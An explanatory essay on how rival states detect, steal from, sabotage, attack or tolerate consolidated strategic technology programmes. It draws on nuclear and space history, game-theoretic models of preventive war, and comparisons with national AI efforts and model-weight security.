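# How rival states use espionage and sabotage against consolidated strategic technology programmes

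## Consolidated programmes and the responses open to rivals

A consolidated programme is a national effort that puts most of a country's work on one strategic technology under a single direction, budget and security system. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Such programmes worry other states because they may soon give one country sole possession of a technology that could shift the balance of power. Rivals have stolen from them, sabotaged them, attacked them openly, bargained over them and sometimes left them alone. It is harder to establish how far these responses changed when either side succeeded. How rivals might respond has been a practical question since 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its annual report to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like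 program" for advanced artificial intelligence (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

### Consolidation and visibility

Consolidation concerns who directs the work, and the state need not employ everyone who does it. Chrysler and DuPont worked on the Manhattan Project as private contractors, but a commentator in the South China Morning Post still treats state control as the project's defining feature. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* similarly argues that the US government initiated and oversaw the whole enterprise, and understood the science it was paying for.

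A programme's visibility, meaning how much outsiders can learn about its existence, aims and progress without breaking into it, is separate from its consolidation. People often confuse consolidation with secrecy, probably because the most famous consolidated programme was also officially secret. Apollo, the American effort to land people on the moon, was both consolidated and visible. One agency, NASA, directed the work, but President Kennedy had set the goal in front of Congress in 1961 and people around the world watched the landing on television.

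American AI development differs from the Manhattan Project on both counts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta announce their models and sell access to them, and each has its own plans, money and security staff. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) observed that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment were all in the private sector, and that governments had already missed the chance to monopolise the technology.

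A programme's visibility also depends on the observer. Soviet espionage made the Manhattan Project much less secret from Moscow than from the American public. A visible programme can still protect its technical core. An AI company advertises what its model can do but guards the model weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware could run a copy of the model.

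Politicians use the Manhattan Project label far more loosely than the definition allows. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up scientific research with AI, and likened it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the work is widely dispersed, judging by figures in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications and spread them over 342 institutions, including 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 national laboratories. Universities lead 168 of the projects. Federal commitments exceed $5 billion, but the money is divided among nuclear energy, quantum computing, new materials and many other fields rather than given to a single team building a single machine.

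Later American measures have added coordination without taking over development. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in the autumn of 2026, will consult federal agencies and report on AI risks within 120 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department created a unit in November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, and that the attorney general said development would remain with "American innovators". If these bodies work as intended, the companies will get some shared protection but keep separate budgets and direction, so the industry will remain dispersed.

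### What consolidation changes for a rival

When a government concentrates scientists and money in one programme at the expense of other uses, a rival can take this as evidence that the government expects the technology to be decisive. A secret programme would not provoke a response until a rival discovered it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers how China might react to a consolidated project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. China might centralise its own work, try harder to steal the technology, or try to slow US development, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Forethought describes the paper as a rough note and has limited confidence in its analysis, and nobody has observed such a sequence with AI.

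Consolidation also puts valuable people, documents and equipment in fewer places. This helps the defender because the state can impose one security system, fund it properly and enforce compartmentation, which limits each person to the information their task requires. Forethought points out, though, that while merging projects reduces the number of security systems a spy can attack, the number of employees and buildings depends on the total size of the effort. A very large single project could therefore offer a spy more openings than several small ones.

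Merging projects can have opposite effects on the risks of theft and sabotage, as a hypothetical example helps to show. Suppose a country has three separate projects, each of which holds everything a thief would want and could finish the work alone, and a rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of penetrating each one. The chance that it penetrates at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A merged project would be safer from theft if the rival's chance of penetrating it were lower than that.

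Now suppose the rival wants to stop the work and has a 10 per cent chance of crippling any one project. It must cripple all three, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the projects are merged, it needs to cripple only one, so its chance is 10 per cent.

Real cases are more complicated. Three otherwise separate companies that depend on the same chip supplier share a single point of failure, because losing that supplier would stop all three. A consolidated programme can duplicate work internally, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued uranium and plutonium bombs side by side. The 10 per cent would not stay fixed either, because a bigger prize attracts a more determined attacker. Forethought expects a single project to draw more serious attacks earlier, before its defences are ready.

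### Lead and critical path

Any claim about what theft or sabotage achieved is a claim about dates, and two terms help to make such claims accurate. A state's lead is the time between when it achieves a capability and when its rival does. The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, so saving time on any other task does not bring that date forward.

Two neighbours are cooking the same dinner. The meat needs two hours in the oven and the potatoes need forty minutes on the stove, and both can cook at once. One neighbour will eat at six and the other at seven. If the slower cook steals a bowl of peeled potatoes from next door, she saves some work but still eats at seven, because only the meat is on the critical path. If she steals a method that roasts the meat twenty minutes faster, she eats at 6.40 and cuts her neighbour's one-hour lead by a third.

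The same arithmetic applies to sabotage. The first neighbour's potatoes have eighty minutes to spare, so hiding them for an hour does not delay her dinner. Hiding them for a hundred minutes delays it by twenty, because the potatoes then become the slowest task.

A stolen report might save a weapons programme's physicists a year of calculation without bringing the first test forward, if the factory that makes the explosive material needs that year anyway. The theft could still help indirectly if the director moves the freed physicists onto the factory's problems. The number of pages or files stolen is therefore a poor guide to the time saved.

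### The five responses

A rival steals secrets to complete its own programme sooner. The victim keeps everything it had, so the theft delays its programme only if it responds with tighter security that slows its work.

Covert sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption that the saboteur conceals. It is meant to delay the victim's programme and does not advance the saboteur's own. Concealment lowers the risk of retaliation and may leave the victim searching for a fault in its own engineering.

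An open attack aims at the same delay, but through destruction that nobody can mistake for an accident. An attack is preventive when a state uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It also affects the victim's decision to build, but the attacker cannot be sure how, since a government that has lost its facilities may give up or commit itself more firmly. A *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear weapons, cited here from Minval Politika's Russian text (2026), credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, though historians dispute this for Iraq.

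Bargaining aims to change a state's decision to build at all. According to the same essay, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early nuclear weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, as Washington offered security guarantees and access to markets and threatened to withdraw military support. Libya abandoned its programme after prolonged pressure from the United States and Britain. These cases suggest that negotiation can work, but South Korea and Taiwan relied on Washington for their defence. A rival of roughly equal strength has no such protection to offer or withdraw.

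Restraint means taking no hostile action, and sometimes also not building a matching programme. A state may hold back because action looks too dangerous or too expensive, or because it hopes that the other side, given no new reason to hurry, will slow down or stop. Minval Politika's text mentions Sweden and Switzerland, which dropped their nuclear weapons plans because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil, which did so after democratic change turned their foreign policies towards regional cooperation. These cases show that states can decide against building a powerful weapon, but they are weaker evidence that a state would let a hostile rival's programme proceed as it approached success.

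A government will often combine these responses. The Soviet Union ran its own bomb project while stealing from the American one.

### Two limits of the evidence

The historical record leaves out operations that nobody detected, so the cases available for study are not a representative sample of those that occurred. Historians learn of a theft when someone catches the spy, a defector talks or a government opens its archives. A theft that stays secret looks to outsiders like the thief's own competence, and successful covert sabotage looks like bad luck or poor workmanship.

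The record may understate or overstate how well espionage and sabotage work. It understates their success if the missing cases are mostly successes, but intelligence services also have reason to exaggerate what they achieved, and the managers of a failing programme have reason to blame saboteurs. Restraint leaves even less evidence, since a state that considered an attack and decided against it may have kept no record that anyone else will read.

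The other limit is that the time saved by theft depends on a counterfactual. To claim that theft saved a state two years, an analyst has to estimate when the state would have succeeded unaided, then subtract the date on which it actually succeeded. Suppose a programme took five years with stolen help, and well-informed people estimate that it would have taken between six and nine without. The theft then saved between one and four years, so a fairly modest disagreement about the length of the unaided programme produces a fourfold disagreement about the effect of the theft.

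Claims about delay have the same weakness. An analyst can use a programme's internal schedule as the baseline, but large projects miss their schedules even without sabotage. Another country's programme can serve as a comparison, but no two countries start with the same industry, scientists or urgency. Participants can estimate how long the work would have taken, but they usually have a reputation at stake. An estimate deserves more trust when several of these methods agree, and when the analyst identifies the task that the operation affected and shows that it was on the critical path.

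### How AI differs as a target

Most of the evidence on these responses comes from nuclear programmes, and in 2026 the historian Adam Tooze sharply criticised the habit of treating AI as their successor. In the Arabic version of a newspaper column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("Artificial intelligence is not the new Manhattan Project"), he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI has grown out of private companies and their balance sheets. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) suspects that people choose historical parallels because they know how the story ended and find the ending reassuring.

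For a thief, the main difference is that an AI model can be copied. A spy who obtained drawings of an atomic bomb still needed uranium or plutonium and the plants to produce it, whereas one who obtains model weights needs only the hardware to run them. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, contrasts bomb materials, which inspectors can track and count, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. Because copying leaves the original in place, an inventory check will not reveal the theft. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

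AI companies also release some of what a rival wants. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that they have a commercial incentive to make their models widely available. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose capability that users can then improve.

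Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* observes that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than model weights. A bomb that destroys one copy of a model also leaves copies stored elsewhere intact. But training a new model takes large data centres with heavy power supplies, which are about as easy to find and hit as any other big industrial site. An attack on AI would therefore threaten a country's next system more than the one it already has.

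An AI programme also has a less definite finishing date than a nuclear one. AI Frontiers contrasts nuclear weapons, which a state either has or lacks, with AI, whose strategic value rises by degrees. Historians can date the first Soviet atomic test, but a lead in AI has to be measured on a particular capability, and analysts who choose different capabilities can find different leads between the same two countries at the same time. A stolen model also loses value as its original owner trains better ones, whereas even an old, crude atomic bomb still changes how other states treat the country that has it.

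The nuclear record is still useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concludes that history can inform policy even where the technologies differ greatly. The lessons most likely to carry over concern how governments behave when they fear falling behind. Lessons about how much a theft speeds up a programme or an air strike delays one depend much more on the technology, because uranium plants and data centres have different critical paths.

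## How rivals detect a programme and judge its progress

A government cannot respond to a rival's programme until it knows the programme exists, and its response depends on when it expects the work to finish. To estimate that date, intelligence analysts first notice that something is under way, then find the sites, measure what goes into them, such as ore, equipment and scientists, and infer how long the remaining work will take. An early mistake carries into the final estimate. For example, an analyst who misses half of a country's uranium will probably predict too late a date for its first bomb, even if the rest of the reasoning is sound.

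### The missing fission papers

Before the Second World War, physicists published freely on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. Soviet scientists read this work closely. The 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* argued, mostly from foreign papers, that a chain reaction in uranium looked achievable.

By then Western scientists had begun to withhold results. In November 1940 Peter Blackett, a scientific adviser to the British government, sent the Royal Society four short papers on uranium fission and explained that they could not be published because of the need for secrecy, according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007).

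In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a nuclear physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on an atomic weapon and had classified their research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile of Flerov, recounts that he wrote to Stalin about this and urged him to restart Soviet nuclear work.

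Such silence is informative only to someone who knows how much a field used to publish. Flerov knew this because he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. He could not tell from the journals where the Western work was happening or how far it had got. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that a Western project existed, so his letter may have mattered less than the spies' reports.

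### Finding Soviet sites and measuring their uranium

After 1945 American analysts tried to follow the Soviet bomb project in much the same way. Many were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project who hoped to track it through published papers. They failed, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), because the weapons facilities lay deep inside the country under the interior ministry and Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began. The historian Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States also had no agents on Soviet soil.

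Western analysts learned about Soviet uranium production from German scientists whom the Soviet Union had taken east. In 1946 one physicist, Adolf Krebs, crossed into western Berlin after a job interview in the east. He described a plant at Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow, where a German team was producing uranium. Western intelligence also intercepted the Germans' letters home, one of which carried an Elektrostal postmark.

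The best measurement of the Soviet atomic programme came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. By January 1947 a source there was reporting that the works shipped 30 tons of extremely pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Chemists could use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and so much of it had no other plausible use. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and judged that they appeared to be building two reactors to produce plutonium.

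But American estimates, which relied on prewar geological surveys, put Soviet stocks at only 514 tons of uranium oxide, with another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. At 60 tons a month, the stock in hand would have run out in less than nine months. The analysts doubted the calcium evidence rather than the geological surveys, and on 1 June 1947 they concluded that the programme was going badly and had too little metal for anything beyond a small pilot reactor. That July, shipping documents showed three rail cars of calcium leaving Bitterfeld for Elektrostal, but the analysts still kept to the geological figures.

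### From inputs to a date

The same report shows how the analysts turned inputs into a completion date. The first American pilot reactor ran in December 1942, 31 months before the first American bomb test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb. According to Steury, their other estimates moved to later dates and then stayed there.

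| Date of estimate | When American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. That report's "most probable" date was nearly four years too late, but its "earliest possible" date was less than a year late. The analysts had been most accurate in 1946, when they had very little evidence and described any such estimate as "at best educated guesswork". The British, who also reasoned mainly from uranium supplies, forecast a bomb by January 1951.

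The Soviets really were short of uranium. They often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while American ore could contain 50 per cent or more. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had helped to buy up 97 per cent of the world's known supply. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and the analysts treated the known deposits as the only ones. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals, and Western intelligence had no direct evidence of it.

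The analysts also missed the help the Soviets had received from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The CIA maintained until at least 1950 that Moscow had gained nothing from them.

Stalin's willingness to impose hardship was even harder to measure. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a completely secret Soviet project would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb. Gordin argues that Groves was judging what the ruined Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances, whereas Stalin could strip factories from occupied Europe and divert resources from an impoverished population without facing unrest.

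A later report by the American research organisation RAND reached almost the opposite conclusion to the CIA's. As quoted in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, it suggested that people should have been surprised at how long the Soviet bomb took, because Soviet physicists had resumed laboratory work in 1943. That early start probably saved less time than RAND implied. According to Gordin, uranium and heavy industry held the project back most, so finishing the physics sooner would not have sped it up.

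### Why the error lasted

In the summer of 1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how fast the Soviets could add to a future stockpile, but did not change its estimate of when they would have their first bomb.

Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, trusted survey data more than reports from secret sources. They may also have had too little time for the subject. The responsible CIA office wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Crises in Germany and Italy seemed more pressing.

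Agreement among forecasters gave false reassurance as well. Many people outside the inner circle of the Manhattan Project predicted "five years", but some may have meant five years to a working reactor and others five years to a first test or a usable stockpile. They also kept repeating the number, so five years from 1945 became five years from 1948. Gordin sees the same vagueness in forecasts of artificial general intelligence. People with more access to secrets also tended to predict a later bomb. Groves knew how much uranium he controlled, which gave him a reason for confidence that outsiders lacked.

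*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes how the government dismantled its wartime intelligence organisation and was slow to rebuild it because officials thought the first Soviet bomb was years away. The weakened organisation kept predicting dates that were too late, which gave officials no reason to hurry. Underestimating a rival's progress can therefore delay both the response and the collection of evidence that would correct the estimate.

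### The overestimated German bomb

A few years earlier the Americans had made the opposite mistake about Germany. From 1942 Allied scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and many believed it was well ahead. They had little information about the German project and reasoned largely from their respect for German science. Houghton notes that scientific intelligence often involves judging what a country could do with a particular weapon by its general scientific ability. Groves reasoned the same way about the Soviet Union, whose engineers and scientists he held in low regard.

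In the summer of 1943 Washington put Groves in charge of all atomic intelligence. A little over a year later, his team found strong evidence that the German project was far behind and would almost certainly not produce a bomb before the war ended. Steury remarks in passing that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but that is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

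The team could follow Allied armies into German-held territory, an advantage nobody would have against the Soviet Union. Houghton nevertheless argues that Soviet secrecy alone does not explain the later intelligence failure. Against Germany, a single organisation had collected the evidence, analysed it and persuaded its own country's leaders to believe it. By the late 1940s, several agencies each had some of the information about the Soviet programme, and none did all three jobs well.

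Fear of a German bomb helped to drive the Manhattan Project, which continued after Groves learned that Germany was not close. Germany turned out to be barely competing, but even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would get the bomb first would have given American leaders strong grounds for building their own. Overestimating a rival is more dangerous when it leads a government to attack. In 2003, a mistaken belief that Iraq had hidden weapons helped lead to the invasion.

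### Measuring the Soviet space programme

The Soviet space programme was easier to notice because Moscow advertised its successes. According to the CIA's *Lunik on Loan*, a Soviet exhibition toured several countries in 1959. It included a Lunik, the upper stage of the vehicle the Soviets used to send probes towards the moon. Some American analysts suspected that it was real, though most people would have expected a model.

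*The Kidnapping of the Lunik* (Finer, 1967), an article in the CIA's internal journal, describes how intelligence officers twice got access to a Lunik, a real Soviet space vehicle that was touring as an exhibit. After one exhibition closed, officers spent about 24 hours with it. The Soviets had removed the engine and most of the electronics, but the officers could measure the structure and estimate the engine's size. At a later stop, a second team diverted the Lunik overnight in transit and returned it the next morning. The Soviets gave no sign that they noticed.

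The second team wanted the factory markings on the parts. The analysts used these to identify the probable manufacturer and three suppliers of electrical components, and to work out that this was the fifth vehicle of its kind. They also learned how the Soviets numbered parts, which could help them trace other space hardware to the plants that made it.

The CIA's *The Real Star Wars?* (2026) makes much larger claims for the operation, crediting the examination with helping to establish the spacecraft's weight, power and payload limits and helping NASA to set its goals and timelines. The agency is praising its own work and does not estimate how much time NASA saved. Finer, more modestly, thought the experience of cooperation between secret operatives and technical specialists might matter more in the long run than the results.

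The officers could easily have damaged the Lunik, but damage to an exhibit with no engine would not have delayed any Soviet mission. Sabotage, if discovered, would also have damaged the prestige the United States was competing for. A 1961 article in the CIA's journal, quoted by the National Security Archive, observed that people were judging the American way of life by the country's skill in space. Measuring the Lunik helped Washington see how far behind it was and what it had to beat.

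The CIA later made a good estimate of Soviet progress towards a moon landing. In April 1964 photo-interpreters reported that the Soviets were building a new launch complex at Tyuratam, in Soviet Central Asia, with two buildings larger than any they had seen there. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an analyst named Stevens concluded that the Soviets were trying to build a very large rocket, but construction was too slow for a crewed moon mission by the end of 1969, the American target date. The launch complex was on the critical path, as uranium production had been for the bomb. Stevens could work from photographs of the building site, whereas the analysts of 1947 could not see the uranium mines.

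The CIA understood some parts of the Soviet space programme much better than others. According to The Space Review, it knew the space doctors because they published, but for years it did not understand the importance of Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, or of the anonymous engineering bureaus that did the central work.

### Exposing Taiwan's nuclear programme

The United States spotted Taiwan's nuclear programme early but struggled to prove what it was for. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and Taiwan began secret work of its own two years later. In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan was seeking weapons and could make a device in about five years, according to Taipei Times (1999). Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. In 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during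 1970s*, American inspectors found signs of secret uranium enrichment, and Chiang declared that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons. Work on the programme continued after this statement.

Taiwan wanted the materials, skills and plant to build a nuclear device within a few months, probably too quickly for Beijing or Washington to intervene (Farley, 2019, *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*). Almost every part of that effort could pass as civilian research, and Taiwan was not trying to finish a bomb, which would have settled whether the work was for weapons.

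Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear energy institute, gave the United States evidence from inside the institute. In *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, a CNN report based partly on an interview with Chang, Cheung says that Chang agreed to talk to the CIA in 1980 and became an informant in 1984. For four years he answered questions about the institute's projects and photographed documents. In the Taipei Times article *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, Chang instead dates the CIA's approach to 1982.

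The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. By March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American specialists dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of irradiated fuel and heavy water, which some reactors need. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* adds that Taiwan's research reactor also shut down that year.

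Sabotage might have damaged some of this equipment, but Taiwan could have repaired it in secret. After the programme was exposed, the Americans could remove the key materials with the government's cooperation and check that they were gone. Taiwan could not easily refuse because it relied on Washington for its defence. Albright and Stricker, in *Taiwan's former nuclear weapons program*, judge that Taiwan was by then close to being able to build weapons rapidly.

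Whether Chang was decisive is disputed. In *台灣核彈* (2026), a Taiwanese book about the programme, 童兆勤 accepts that the CIA recruited Chang but doubts that he had been a high-level source for years. American inspectors visited the institute regularly, and a new hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material, was in plain view. 童兆勤 asks why Washington did not act on that evidence sooner, and why it gave up a spy in such a senior post when another inspection would have been enough.

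A hot cell also has civilian uses, so inspectors who saw one still had to show what Taiwan meant to do with it. David Albright told Cheung that Taiwan's cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that Chang supplied evidence the government could not deny. Farley reports that American officials thought Chang's information was specific enough for Taiwan to identify him as its source. Prosecuting him would have embarrassed both governments.

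By late 1988 Washington no longer had serious concerns about Taiwan's nuclear programme. But the island's scientists still had their expertise, and in 1999 the Taipei Times reported that experts thought Taiwan could build a nuclear weapon quickly, possibly within a year.

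## How a rival chooses between theft, sabotage, attack and restraint

Once a government has estimated when a rival's programme will finish, it has to decide how to respond. War harms both sides, so two governments that foresee how a war would end should be able to agree, without fighting, on terms that reflect the likely result. Political scientists have several explanations for why such bargains fail, and one fits a rival's weapons programme especially well.

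### The commitment problem

A state that is about to acquire a powerful weapon can offer its rival generous terms, but it cannot credibly promise to keep offering them once it has the weapon, because no court or police force could hold it to its word. The rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even if neither government wants a war for its own sake. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

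James Fearon gave a condition for it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states share something worth 1 unit a year, such as the revenue from a disputed region, and the winner of a war would keep all of it for good. The condition uses four quantities:

- p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war this year.
- p₂ is its chance from next year on, once it has grown stronger.
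- c is what a war would cost the declining state.
- δ (delta) is the value today of one unit received next year, and lies between 0 and 1.

A permanent income of 1 unit a year is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. If the declining state attacks now, it can therefore expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole unit this year. From next year the rising state will concede only what its rival could gain by fighting, so waiting is worth at most

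1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

Attacking beats even the most generous peace when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of income is worth 10 units, and a war would reduce the declining state's payoff by 2 units. The rising state's chance of winning is 30 per cent now and will be 60 per cent next year. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 units to the declining state, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 2.8, so it attacks. If the rising state's chance would grow only to 35 per cent next year, waiting could be worth as much as 5.05 units and the two sides could reach a deal.

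The size and speed of the shift matter most. The cost of war has little effect in this example because a declining state that waits will later have to accept terms no better than what it would get by fighting then, after subtracting the cost of war. But the calculation assumes that victory settles the dispute permanently, which is doubtful when the loser can rebuild its programme.

### Uncertainty and the invasion of Iraq

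Fearon's rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does, as a country might through economic growth. A weapons programme is different because a government chooses to start it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyse this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If rivals can see the programme and would attack to stop it, a sensible government does not start it, and peace holds. If the government can hide the work, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can react. Rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion.

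Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that have no programme. An effective threat discourages most governments from starting one, but rivals cannot see that these governments have held back and may still suspect them.

Whether a government attacks a rival can depend on the quality of inspections. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is secretly building a bomb. It would lose 2 units by attacking and 10 by letting the rival finish the bomb. Inspectors search and find nothing. If they had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real programme, the chance that one exists falls to about 29 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is then 2.9, so the government still attacks. If they had a 90 per cent chance of detecting one, the chance that it exists falls to about 9 per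 cent and the expected loss to 0.9, so the government holds back.

Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and made false statements about its weapons. It readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they had found no revived nuclear programme by the time the invasion began the following March. In their account, the US government was not reassured because it believed that inspectors could miss a hidden programme, and it expected to defeat Iraq easily. A government that had decided on war for other reasons would also have dismissed the findings, so the case illustrates the theory but is weaker as evidence for it.

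### Hassling as an alternative to war

Besides fighting or waiting, a government facing a rising rival can use low-level operations to try to weaken it. In *Hassling* (2021), the political scientist Peter Schram argued that such operations can prevent a larger war by weakening the rising state, though the usual worry is that they escalate. He compares them to a steam valve because they relieve the pressure for a preventive war, with smaller losses than the war would bring. His examples of hassling in other work include the Stuxnet computer worm and Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

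The model in Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, has two players, a rising state and a rival, who divide a prize worth 1 in total. They move in this order:

1. The rising state chooses how much to invest in its new technology. The investment, t, would raise its chance of winning a future war from p₁ to p₁ + t.
2. The rival sees the investment and can accept it, go to war at once, or hassle. Hassling of intensity h reduces the rising state's chance to p₁ + t − h, but cannot push it below p₁.
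3. If there has been no war, the rival offers the rising state a share of the prize.
4. The rising state accepts the offer or fights with whatever strength it then has.

Hassling at level h imposes a loss of h²/F on the rival, where F is its ability to hassle. Because h is squared, each further step adds a larger loss than the last. The rival does best at h = F/2, since beyond that point the added loss exceeds what the extra hassling saves.

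Let c again be the rival's cost of war and r the rising state's. Without hassling, the rival tolerates any investment up to c + r, because war would cost the two states that much in total. If it can hassle, the limit rises to c + r + F/4. Suppose both costs are 0.1 and F is 0.4. The limit is then 0.2 without hassling and 0.3 with it. The rival would go to war over an investment of 0.25 if it could not hassle. Because it can, it damages the programme and makes a deal instead.

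The rising state does not know F exactly, because it can see its rival's aircraft, exercises and past operations but not a secret cyber weapon or the rival's willingness to use it. This uncertainty can help the rival, but the rival can lose that advantage if it publicly improves its ability to hassle.

Suppose the rising state thinks its rival is equally likely to be a weak hassler, with F at 0.2, or a skilled one, with F at 0.4. A weak rival would go to war over any investment above 0.25, and a skilled one over any above 0.30, so the rising state invests 0.25 to avoid war with either. If p₁ is 0.3, a weak rival ends up with 0.60, the same as it would have got from war. A skilled rival gets 0.65 because the rising state limited its investment in case the rival was weak.

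Now suppose the rival publicly gets better at hassling, so that F becomes 0.36 for a weak hassler and 0.44 for a skilled one. The rising state can safely invest 0.29. A weak rival still gets 0.60, but a skilled one gets only 0.62, even though hassling has become easier for it, because the rising state has taken advantage of its more predictable behaviour.

The rising state may also invest more and accept some risk of war. Suppose it thinks there is a four-in-five chance that its rival is skilled, and F rises from 0.20 to 0.24 for a weak rival and from 0.28 to 0.48 for a skilled one. The rising state's best investment then increases from 0.25 to 0.32. A skilled rival would hassle in response, but a weak one would go to war, so the chance of war rises from zero to one in five.

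Schram shows that, across a broad class of models, predictability and emboldenment are the only two ways such improvements can leave the rival worse off. The improvements do not always hurt the rival. If it could wreck every foreign programme with almost no expense or risk, its enemies might not start one. But that would take extraordinary ability, and a determined government may accept heavy losses or find ways to protect its facilities.

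Schram explains the Iraq case differently from Debs and Monteiro. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Schram raises the possibility that Saddam Hussein may have learned from this to expect limited bombing if he defied the inspectors, and so took risks he would have avoided if he had expected an invasion instead. This would plausibly explain a puzzling decision, but it depends on what Saddam actually concluded from the bombing.

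The claim that hassling prevents war is also harder to support outside the models. The 2021 article uses three cases: Israel's strike on Syria, American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after the article appeared. Hassling may have postponed those wars, but it did not remove the reasons for them. The strongest case is Syria, where Israel destroyed a single reactor before it began operating.

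Two other theoretical papers suggest how limited conflict might avert war. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder find that when a rival can respond in moderation, a rising state can show peaceful intentions by limiting its demands. If the rival could respond only with full-scale war, this restraint would reveal much less, since even a hostile state might hold back. In *Hassling as Money Burning*, hostilities that would continue after a major war reduce what the victor would gain, so the declining state has less reason to start one.

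### What preceded attacks on nuclear programmes

These models can fit almost any decision if the analyst can choose the numbers, so historical data provide a better check. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They defined an attack as state-sanctioned force against facilities related to a weapons programme, intended to delay development of the bomb. This includes wartime bombing as well as surprise raids in peacetime.

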